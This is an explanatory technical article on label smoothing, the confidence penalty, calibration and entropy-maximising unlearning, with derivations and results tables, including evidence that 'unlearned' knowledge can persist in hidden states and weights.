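# Training models toward uniform or reference distributions: label smoothing, outlier exposure and maximum-entropy unlearning

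## What it means to train a model toward ignorance

Supervised training usually gives a neural network a correct label for each input and adjusts the network's weights until it assigns that label a high probability. Some methods replace the label with a probability distribution over the possible answers. This distribution may be uniform, with equal probability on every answer, or it may imitate the output of a model that never learned a particular fact. Mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the correct label keeps a classifier from becoming overconfident. A uniform distribution can also replace the label entirely, to make a model behave as if it did not know something, such as the category of an unfamiliar image or a private person's date of birth.

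A network trained to behave as if it were ignorant can still contain the knowledge. A uniform output also does not always resemble the output of an ignorant model.

### Logits, losses and entropy

A classifier with K possible answers ends in a layer that computes K real numbers, one per answer. These are the logits, z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

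Only the differences between logits affect p, because adding the same constant to all of them multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A language model has the same kind of final layer, but its possible answers are tokens (the words and word fragments in its vocabulary), and it produces a new distribution at every position in the text.

Training also needs a loss, a number that grows as p moves away from the target t. The usual one is cross-entropy, −Σ_k t_k log p_k. If the target puts all the probability on the correct answer, this reduces to −log p_correct, which is zero when p_correct is 1 and grows without limit as p_correct approaches zero. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises with each logit, and training changes the weights to move the logits in the opposite direction. For cross-entropy after a softmax, the gradient on logit k is p_k − t_k.

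Entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log K, at the uniform distribution u. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so four equally likely answers have an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.386 nats. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k), measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the target t plus KL(t‖p). Since the target's entropy is constant, minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL(t‖p).

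### Four targets for one question

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the choices are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The table below shows four outputs one could train a model to produce. The last row is an invented example of how someone might guess if they had heard of the cities but never learned the answer.

| Target | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Entropy (nats) |
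|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Reference distribution | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.21 |

Training a model to answer "Perth" makes it misinformed rather than ignorant, because its output is as certain as before. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, lists training on plausible wrong answers among the existing techniques. The technique is attractive because the replies look more natural than a refusal. But a model that guessed on questions with four options would get a quarter of them right. To get every one wrong, it needs either information about which answer is correct or a memorised list of false answers.

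The uniform target avoids this, and it doesn't require working out what an ignorant model would have said. But it removes more than the fact. The person in the last row still knows that Sydney is large and famous, and so favors it. A reference distribution keeps that preference, but it has to be obtained somehow. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines its ideal objective as a distance to the output of a model without the knowledge, then uses approximations because that model is not available in practice.

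A model can also be trained without a target distribution. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, lowering the probability of the right answer without specifying a replacement. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must move to other outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in a popular method related to gradient ascent, where the probability moves to paraphrases of the content the method was meant to remove. This is one reason to specify the entire distribution.

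### Two losses that pull toward uniform

There are two natural ways to ask for a uniform output, and they correspond to the two orders of the KL divergence.

The first is cross-entropy with the uniform distribution as target:

L₁ = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k = log K + KL(u‖p)

Because log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), this equals log Σ_j exp(z_j) − (1/K) Σ_k z_k. Differentiating with respect to z_k gives p_k from the first term and 1/K from the second, so the gradient is

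∂L₁/∂z_k = p_k − 1/K

The second loss puts the model's own distribution first:

L₂ = KL(p‖u) = Σ_k p_k log(K p_k) = log K − H(p)

Minimising L₂ is therefore the same as maximising entropy. Its gradient takes one more step, because p now appears both as the weight and inside the logarithm. The softmax has derivative ∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j(1 − p_k) for j = k and −p_j p_k otherwise. The chain rule then gives p_k(log p_k + 1) − p_k Σ_j p_j(log p_j + 1). The ones cancel, and the remaining sum is −H(p), which leaves

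∂L₂/∂z_k = p_k (log p_k + H(p))

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, give the same expression with the opposite sign because they differentiate the entropy itself. They also observe that label smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the correct label, differs from a direct penalty on confidence in the direction of the divergence.

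Both losses are lowest at the uniform distribution, but their gradients differ greatly far from it. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.97 and each of the other cities 0.01, the L₁ gradient on the Canberra logit is 0.97 − 0.25 = 0.72. The distribution's entropy is 0.168 and log 0.97 is −0.030, so the L₂ gradient is 0.97 × (0.168 − 0.030), or about 0.13. If the model becomes more confident, with 0.9997 on Canberra and 0.0001 on each of the others, the L₁ gradient rises to 0.75, while the L₂ gradient drops to about 0.003.

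As the model approaches complete certainty, L₁ still pushes with a strength close to 1 − 1/K, while the push from L₂ falls to zero. L₁ gives every log p_k the same weight, 1/K, so the loss grows without bound as any single p_k approaches 0. L₂ weights each log p_k by p_k, and p log p goes to zero as p approaches either 0 or 1. With K = 4, L₂ reaches its maximum of log 4 ≈ 1.386 when the model is fully certain, and the loss surface there is flat.

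Plain entropy maximisation is weakest on whatever the model is most certain of. This is a drawback for unlearning, because well-memorised facts are often the ones somebody wants removed. Optimisers that rescale gradients soften the effect, but when a batch mixes certain and uncertain examples, the certain ones still contribute least to the update.

Near the uniform distribution, both losses have a gradient of approximately p_k − 1/K, which shrinks as the output flattens. Training with either loss therefore tends to stop slightly short of uniform, and the small remaining difference can matter a great deal. To avoid this, *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) proposes a loss built from the maximum and the mean of the logits. This loss is zero only when all logits are equal, and its gradient does not shrink as they approach equality.

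### Flat is not the same as calibrated, or as ignorant

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often that answer is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this formally as the requirement that, for every p between 0 and 1, a prediction made with confidence p has probability p of being correct.

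The standard summary of the failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n test predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B_m by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The result depends somewhat on the number of bins, a weakness that Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) point out in their comparison of calibration methods, *Calibration of Neural Networks*.

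Ordinary networks are typically overconfident. Guo and colleagues measured ECE values mostly between 4% and 10% in the networks of 2017, and 16.5% for a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They reduced that classifier's ECE to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T, chosen on held-out data. The method still helps, but much more for some models than others. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a temperature of 1.6 cuts the ECE of the language model Qwen3.5-27B from 0.144 to 0.062, while that of Gemma4-31B-Base, which was better calibrated to begin with, only falls from 0.077 to 0.075.

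Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a positive constant T. It never changes which answer is most probable. A T above 1 flattens the distribution and a T below 1 sharpens it. As T grows without limit, the probability of each of the K possible answers approaches 1/K. Anyone can therefore make a knowledgeable model's outputs nearly uniform with a large T. This removes no knowledge from the network, and multiplying the scaled logits by T restores the original outputs.

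A model can retain knowledge even when its output is almost uniform. Suppose that after training toward uniform, a model outputs p = (0.26, 0.247, 0.247, 0.247) on four-choice questions, with the last three figures rounded, and its top choice is right 90% of the time. The entropy is 1.3860 nats out of a possible 1.3863, so the training would appear to have succeeded completely if judged by entropy alone. But the model's confidence is 64 points below its accuracy, which gives an ECE of 0.64, about four times that of the worst uncalibrated network that Guo and colleagues report. The knowledge is all in a gap of roughly 0.05 between the top logit and the rest. Dividing the logits by T = 0.01 multiplies that gap by 100 and raises the confidence in the top choice to about 98%. A T of about 0.016 would bring it to 90% and calibrate the model.

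Now take a second model with the same output probabilities, including 26% on its top choice for every question, but whose top choice is right only 25% of the time. This model does not know the answers, and it is also calibrated to within one percentage point. Sharpening its logits makes it 98% confident but still wrong three times out of four. Because the two models have the same entropy and differ only in the accuracy of their top choices, high entropy is weak evidence of lost knowledge unless that accuracy is reported too.

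A uniform output can also reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for measuring uncertainty, uses the customary division between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. A model with perfect knowledge of a fair four-sided die should give each face a probability of 0.25, and a model with no idea about a question whose four options look equally good should give each option the same probability. The output distribution is identical in both cases, and no amount of accuracy testing on one question can distinguish them. Methods that try to do so must also represent uncertainty about the model, for instance with a distribution over several predictors.

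### What a missing fact looks like in a language model

A uniform distribution is a conceivable guess over four answer choices, but not over a whole vocabulary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the question "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" A model may well lack that fact, but the question still calls for a date, so a sensible guess spreads probability over the days of the year. If each date were a single output, complete ignorance of the day would mean a probability of about 1/365 for each, with an entropy of 5.9 nats. A uniform distribution over tokens would give a comma or an unrelated word fragment the same probability as "March".

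*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a language model satisfying a suitable calibration condition must produce false but plausible statements at a certain minimum rate when it comes to arbitrary facts, meaning those whose truth cannot be inferred from the training data. Ignorance in a good predictor therefore takes the form of probability spread across the plausible answers, so we should expect it to produce fluent wrong answers rather than noise.

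Xu and colleagues measured the difference directly. They had GPT-5.5 write 50 questions and answers about invented facts, which the model under test could hardly have memorised, and compared them with 50 about real facts. They then examined the model's predictions at the positions where the fact appears. The values in the right-hand column below are calculated rather than measured, for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens like the one in their experiment.

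| | Real facts | Invented facts | Uniform over the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 3.96 | 11.8 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.000008 |
| Probability of the top five tokens | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.00004 |

An entropy of 3.96 nats is equivalent to a choice among about 52 equally likely tokens. The model had around fifty effective candidates when it didn't know the fact, compared with around four when it did, while the probabilities of the other 127,900 or so tokens barely differed. Xu and colleagues take this rise in entropy as grounds for maximising entropy on the tokens that carry a fact. Their results support raising entropy, but not raising it to the maximum of 11.8 nats, about three times what they measured when the model didn't know the fact. Fifty prompts of each sort is a small sample, but the gap between 4 and 11.8 nats is too wide for that to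 matter much.

Classifiers have a similar problem. Pereyra and colleagues point out that, given a picture of a BMW, a network that assigns a probability of 10⁻³ to "Audi" and 10⁻⁹ to "carrot" is better than one that does the reverse. The probabilities of wrong answers are part of what the network has learned. A classifier that had never been trained on BMWs would presumably still give "Audi" a higher probability than "carrot", but training toward a uniform target removes that difference as well as the ability to name the car.

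### Output, hidden states and weights

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked some data, fact or ability. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains those on which the model should still perform well. The ideal is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, which serves as the standard of comparison when retraining is feasible. Ren and colleagues describe the task as finding an output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained model.

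That definition covers only a model's outputs, and there is a reasonable argument for limiting it to them. Pereyra and colleagues, following earlier work on distillation, suggest viewing a model's knowledge as the distribution it produces for each input rather than as its parameter values. On this view, a model is ignorant if its outputs match those of an ignorant model, whatever its internals. This view is convenient for designing losses, but it works less well if someone else can inspect the network's internals or train it further.

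A network computes hidden states between its input and output. These are vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and the weights are the fixed numbers that determine how the network computes them. Knowledge can be present in the hidden states but absent from the output, or stored in the weights without appearing in the hidden states for a given prompt. Shankar and colleagues organize their survey around a matching scale. The shallowest level is behavioural suppression, where the model no longer produces the content under ordinary prompting. The next is attenuation, where the internal traces are weaker but partial recovery may still be possible. They count only true forgetting as complete, which requires the model to be equivalent to the retrained model in both its outputs and its internals, and they find no method in the families they review that achieves it. A simpler distinction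 is between suppression, which stops knowledge from reaching the output, and erasure, which removes it from the network.

Because of the softmax, a model's hidden state can contain information that does not show in its output. The last layer multiplies the hidden state R by a matrix W to get the logits. Suppose there is a direction v in the space of hidden states for which every entry of Wv is the same number. Moving R along v then adds the same constant to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. A network could therefore store an answer as a position along v without affecting any output probability. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. If the entries of Wv are equal to within ε, then the information about the sensitive content that is visible in the output, given the prompt, is at most ε² times the variance of the signal along v. The information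 in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not depend on W, so it can stay arbitrarily large while the information in the output goes to zero.

The theorem shows that, under some assumptions about noise, two models can match in their outputs but differ in their hidden states. Only experiments can show whether this happens in a particular model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes the corresponding point about evaluation, that a model that matches the retrained model at the output may not match it in the layer just below.

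Many unlearning experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Removing the added weights restores the original model. Ren and colleagues note that such a method cannot erase what the base model learned, whatever loss function it uses.

Two methods can test whether a model still holds knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. A probe is a small model trained to read information from another network's hidden states. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen, the information is still there in usable form. A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. If the knowledge returns much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the weights had kept some of it. Failure to find the knowledge with either method is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a better probe or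 a different fine-tuning set might have succeeded.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) uses both fine-tuning and a probe to test for one suppressed secret, a string that the original model produced after a certain prefix. Fine-tuning on the secret itself brought its probability back above 0.90 within one to three gradient steps, depending on which part of the network the edit had changed. For the edit that the paper mainly studies, one step was enough, and a probe read the secret from the edited model with a score of 1.000 throughout. After fifty steps of fine-tuning on material that did not contain the secret, its probability was still below 0.0026, so someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the secret was gone.

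## Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Label smoothing keeps the correct label and mixes a little of the uniform distribution into it. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced it for image classifiers. If y is the correct class and ε is a small number chosen in advance, the target for class k is

t_k = (1 − ε)·1[k = y] + ε/K

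where 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Szegedy and colleagues derive this as the average effect of a noisy labelling process, which starts from the true label and, with probability ε, replaces it with a class drawn at random. The draw can land on the true class again, so that class ends up with slightly more than 1 − ε.

The aim was to reduce overfitting. With an ordinary label, the gradient on the correct logit is p_y − 1, which is negative for any finite logits. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the correct logit and the others, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. A smoothed target limits this gap. With K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The softmax matches these values when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91 ≈ 4.5. If the network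 gives the correct class 0.99, the gradient is 0.99 − 0.91 = +0.08, and training lowers the logit.

In general, the best logit gap with K classes is ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.1, this is about 9.1 for 1,000 classes and 14.0 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the same ε allows larger logit gaps in a language model.

Label smoothing originally reduced error on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, by only around 0.2 percentage points, according to *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019). But it adds almost no overhead to an image classifier. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports that smoothing is now so common on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it.

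### The confidence penalty, and a sign error

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the smoothed loss splits into two parts:

L_smooth = (1 − ε)(−log p_y) + ε KL(u‖p) + constant

The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues instead adds the model's negative entropy to the ordinary loss, with a weight β:

L_penalty = −log p_y − β H(p) = −log p_y + β KL(p‖u) + constant

Apart from the weights, the two differ only in the order of the KL divergence.

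Pereyra and colleagues print the label smoothing loss with a minus sign in front of KL(u‖p). The sign must be a plus, as it is in the derivations by Xia and colleagues and in *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence*. Minimising the printed loss would push the output away from uniform, and the loss would have no lower limit because KL(u‖p) is unbounded above. Reversing the divergence in the printed formula to KL(p‖u) would also reward low entropy, which contradicts their own confidence penalty. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, repeat the minus sign, then expand the term as if the sign were a plus.

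The penalty also has a finite best gap, though a less convenient one. At the minimum all wrong classes have equal probability, and setting the gradient to zero gives

p_y · (logit gap) = 1/β

With ten classes, β = 0.1 gives a gap of about 10 and a confidence of 0.9996, while β = 1 gives a gap of 2.1 and a confidence of 0.48. Pereyra and colleagues found that these weights worked best on two ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST respectively. Because entropy maximisation is weak near certainty, a weight of 0.1 hardly restrains a network that fits its training data, whereas smoothing with ε = 0.1 limits its confidence to 0.91.

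Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version that applies the penalty only when the entropy falls below a threshold. It converged faster in their initial experiments, but it adds another setting to tune, and they mostly used the version without a threshold.

### Results by task

The table gives test results from Pereyra and colleagues. Lower is better in every row except translation, where a higher BLEU score means more overlap with human translations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word.

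| Task | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (% error) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Small photographs, CIFAR-10 (% error) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Word prediction, Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| Speech, TIMIT (% phoneme error) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Speech, Wall Street Journal (% word error) | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 |

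The speech results and the penalty's gain in word prediction are convincing, but the other results are weaker. The MNIST figures have margins of ±0.06. On CIFAR-10, the penalty stopped helping once the training data included altered copies of the images. In translation, both methods added more than one BLEU point to a model without dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training). With dropout, smoothing added only 0.11 points and the penalty made no measurable difference. These methods therefore seem to overlap a good deal with other protections against overfitting.

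Label smoothing was easier to tune than the confidence penalty, since an ε of 0.1 was best in most tasks, while the best penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 2.5. Pereyra and colleagues also tried unigram smoothing, a non-uniform variant that spreads ε according to how often each label occurs. It gave the lowest word error on the Wall Street Journal recordings, 11.0%, and was the least sensitive to ε. On those recordings, uniform smoothing and the penalty both needed a workaround because they assigned probability to tokens that never occur as labels, such as the start-of-sequence marker.

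### Smoothing in language models

These experiments measured accuracy and related scores, but much of the later interest in smoothing concerns calibration. Language models are often poorly calibrated after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and replies. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at ε = 0.1. The table shows the expected calibration error on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

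| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Calibration improved in all nine cases, and accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. But when Huang and colleagues compared LLaMA3 models of different sizes, smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter model much more than the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter models.

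They attribute this to a limit on how confident a small model can be. If no entry of the D-dimensional last hidden state exceeds σ_h in absolute value, and the final matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most σ_C, then the logit vector has length at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C σ_h. For a given length, entropy is lowest when one logit is high and all the others are equal. At the maximum length, the gap between them is then almost exactly ρ√D, so the top token's probability is at most about 1/(1 + (|V| − 1)e^(−ρ√D)), where |V| is the vocabulary size. A large vocabulary and a small D both lower this ceiling. Smoothing only reduces confidence, so it can't help a model that isn't overconfident.

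The theorem gives a valid bound, but that bound may not be what limits these models. ρ differs between models and changes during training. Gemma2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden size of only 2,304, so smoothing should have helped it less than most models, yet it improved the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits. However, capping shrinks large logits, which by the same theorem should raise the minimum entropy rather than lower it. The finding about the LLaMA models looks better supported than the explanation for it.

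Smoothing also takes more memory in language models. Efficient implementations of ordinary cross-entropy avoid storing the full table of logits, which has one row per token and one column per vocabulary entry. These implementations often don't support smoothing, which adds the sum of all the logits to the loss. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's vocabulary, a standard PyTorch implementation with smoothing needed 28,000 MB for the loss and its gradients, and a compiled version needed 16,000 MB. Huang and colleagues wrote a routine that processes the table in blocks and needs 1,164 MB. It takes about 10 milliseconds longer than the compiled version, which takes 62.

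Fine-tuning on material a model already knows can harm its calibration more than fine-tuning on unknown material. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether Llama3-8B already answered them correctly over repeated attempts, then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of known and unknown material. Calibration was best with only unknown material and worsened as the known share rose, beginning with a share of one fifth. On known material, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, whereas on unknown material the two rose together.

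Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead keep all the data and apply smoothing only to examples the model seems to know, which they identify during training by a low loss on the correct answer. On five multiple-choice tasks, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama3-8B gave calibration errors of 9.5% to 20.5%, and selective smoothing reduced them to between 2.0% and 8.9% without lowering accuracy. Smoothing every example lowered accuracy on the task. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, who tested general knowledge after broad instruction tuning rather than performance on the material being taught.

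### Calibrated on average, but harder to trust

A classifier that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to accept. It lacks refinement, the separation between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Singh and colleagues measure refinement by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 100% means perfect separation and 50% means none.

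Their main objection to smoothing is that calibration error can fall without any gain in refinement. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, the absolute values in the formula for ECE drop out, leaving

ECE = average confidence − accuracy

Lowering every confidence therefore reduces the error, at least until some bins become underconfident. Singh and colleagues then derive a formula linking ECE to AUROC, but this step seems mistaken. The formula needs the classifier's accuracy, but they insert a known expression for how accurately a confidence threshold separates right answers from wrong ones, averaged over thresholds. For one of their networks, which is 94% accurate, the expression gives about 55%.

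The experiments do not depend on that formula. All values below are percentages, listed in the order ordinary training / label smoothing / confidence penalty.

| Data and network | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.80 / 3.86 / 4.32 | 90.9 / 76.0 / 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.69 / 3.82 / 2.37 | 93.8 / 73.5 / 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 2.83 / 2.80 / 2.18 | 92.1 / 73.6 / 92.8 |
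| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 8.47 / 8.22 / 6.10 | 87.1 / 81.4 / 86.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.37 / 5.86 / 2.02 | 86.8 / 85.1 / 86.4 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the AUROC by 15 to 20 points. It improved calibration by at most one point, and in two of the five rows it made calibration worse. The confidence penalty did much less harm. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because their penalty was weak, which fits the calculation above for small β, although the penalty calibrated better than smoothing in four of the five rows. They also suspect that the harm depends on overfitting, since their ordinary networks reached almost 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only about 78% on ImageNet.

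Lowering all confidences alike can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave their order unchanged. The smoothed target does preserve the order, so a network that fitted it perfectly would rank its answers as well as before. Xia and colleagues trace the harm to what happens when the fit is imperfect. Let P_error be the probability that the network's top class is wrong for a given input. Averaged over the possible labels, the gradient on the top logit is p_top − (1 − P_error) in ordinary training. With smoothing it becomes p_top − (1 − ε)(1 − P_error) − ε/K. The difference is

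ε(1 − P_error − 1/K)

Smoothing reduces confidence most on the predictions most likely to be correct. With K = 10 and ε = 0.1, it adds a downward push of 0.09 when the top class is certainly right, 0.04 when it is right half the time, and −0.01 (a slight upward push) when it is certainly wrong.

This matters for selective classification, where a system accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person or a fallback. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. Xia and colleagues trained two ImageNet classifiers and a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, varying only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced risk when the system accepted every prediction. As the threshold rose and coverage fell, the smoothed models had higher risk than the unsmoothed ones, and more smoothing widened the gap. To keep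 risk within 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed models had to reject almost every image. In one street scene, a smoothed and an unsmoothed model both mistook part of the sidewalk for road, but the smoothed model did so with high confidence and the unsmoothed model with much less.

The ImageNet results of the two groups are easy to reconcile. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while performance under a strict error limit depends on the few mistakes with the highest confidence, so a drop of less than two points in AUROC can still matter under such a limit. Ordinary training is also a viable alternative, since a single ordinary network was highly competitive with specialised uncertainty methods at selective prediction in the ImageNet benchmark of Hofman and colleagues.

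It is less clear whether smoothing hurts refinement in language models. Huang and colleagues judge smoothing by accuracy and calibration error, neither of which would show a loss of refinement. For fine-tuning without smoothing, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps on unknown material and 0.77 on known material. Fine-tuning on known facts thus seems to hurt refinement as well as calibration, but these results don't show whether smoothing would repair the damage or add to it.

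### Remedies

The simplest repair, logit normalisation, requires no change to training. It divides each input's logits by a measure of their overall size before computing the confidence, whereas temperature scaling uses the same divisor for every input. Xia and colleagues show that this adjustment raises uncertainty as the top logit grows, which counteracts the uneven effect of smoothing. In their experiments, it recovered the lost selective performance. The recovery also shows that the logits still contained information about which answers were reliable, although the usual confidence score did not reflect it.

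In *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, Liu and JaJa (2020) replace the uniform distribution in label smoothing with one based on class similarity, so that the target for a dolphin gives "seal" more probability than "rose". They keep 1 − α on the correct class k and divide α among the other classes k′ in proportion to exp(−β d(k, k′)), where d is a distance between classes and β controls how uneven the division is (β = 0 makes it uniform). They tried distances between the images' pixels, compressed representations of the images, and word embeddings of the class names (vectors that place words of similar meaning close together).

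Word embeddings worked best. For a ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the calibration error was 24.95% with ordinary labels, 5.24% with uniform smoothing and 1.23% with word-embedding targets. When Liu and JaJa measured calibration over the probabilities of all classes instead of only the top one, the error was 10.92% with uniform smoothing and 2.12% with word-embedding targets. This supports the view that a good classifier should not spread probability evenly over the wrong answers. These calibration results don't show that similarity targets avoid the loss of refinement.

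In the same experiments, temperature scaling gave a lower calibration error for the top class than uniform smoothing did in all six combinations of network and dataset. This weakens the case for using uniform smoothing to calibrate, since someone who only wants calibrated image classifiers can train with ordinary labels and fit a temperature afterwards.

Lienen and Hüllermeier proposed label relaxation in 2021. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes it as replacing the label with a set of admissible distributions, which are all those within a distance α of the original label. The method then uses the member of the set that gives the lowest loss as the target. If the loss is a KL divergence and α = 0.1, any output that gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.9 has zero loss, however the remaining probability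 is divided among the wrong classes. A confidence of 0.99 is therefore not penalised, whereas label smoothing would reduce it. The thresholded confidence penalty similarly has no effect once the model's output is acceptable.

Hanselle and colleagues compared relaxation with smoothing in reward models, which learn to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. They trained the models on comparisons about helpfulness and tested them on comparisons about harmlessness. When they chose the settings using helpfulness data, smoothing had an error rate of 48.0% and a calibration error of 0.067, against 48.3% and 0.073 for relaxation. When they used harmlessness data instead, the error rates were 46.4% for smoothing and 45.9% for relaxation, and both calibration errors were 0.024. This is a poor test of the difference between the methods, because the error rates are all close to the 50% expected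 from guessing, and because relaxation's freedom to distribute probability among wrong answers has no effect when there is only one wrong answer.

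## What label smoothing removes from a network's representations

The label smoothing loss depends only on a network's outputs, but training with it also changes the hidden states. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that smoothing packs the representations of images from the same class tightly together in the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. In the process, the network loses much of the information about how an individual image resembles other classes.

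### Tight clusters, equally far apart

The final layer holds one weight vector w_k per class, which Müller and colleagues call the class's template. If x is the vector of penultimate-layer activations, the logit of class k is xᵀw_k, leaving aside the bias. The squared distance from x to the template is

‖x − w_k‖² = xᵀx − 2xᵀw_k + w_kᵀw_k

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually about the same, so a higher logit means that x lies closer to that class's template. A smoothed target gives all the wrong classes equal probability. To match it, the network must place x equally far from all the wrong templates and keep the same gap between the correct logit and the others for every image of a class. Ordinary labels impose neither condition, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class.

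To see the effect, Müller and colleagues pick three classes, find the plane through their templates, and project the activations of images from those classes onto it. The projection preserves the differences between the three logits and discards everything else in x.

The images formed broad clusters with ordinary labels, but smoothing at ε = 0.1 pulled the training images into tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. This happened even where smoothing barely changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it, and on ImageNet it was 80.9% either way. Validation images were more spread out, so the network's confidence still varied between new images.

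One figure plots a network's representations of photographs of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish). With ordinary labels, the representations covered a continuous range between the poodles and the tench, so a poodle photograph's position indicated how tench-like it was. With label smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at a constant distance from the tench template, and this information was almost gone.

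Ordinary training also moves toward this geometry if it goes on long enough, an effect known as neural collapse. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, analyse an idealised network whose penultimate activations can take any values, subject to a penalty on their size and on the size of the weights. With or without smoothing, the optimum has each class collapsed to a single point and all the points equally far apart. Their solution implies that the gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

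log(K / (ε + c) − K + 1)

where c grows with the size penalty. Smoothing and the penalty simply add up, and with c = 0 this is the best gap for label smoothing given earlier. At the optimum, then, smoothing affects the scale of the arrangement but not its shape.

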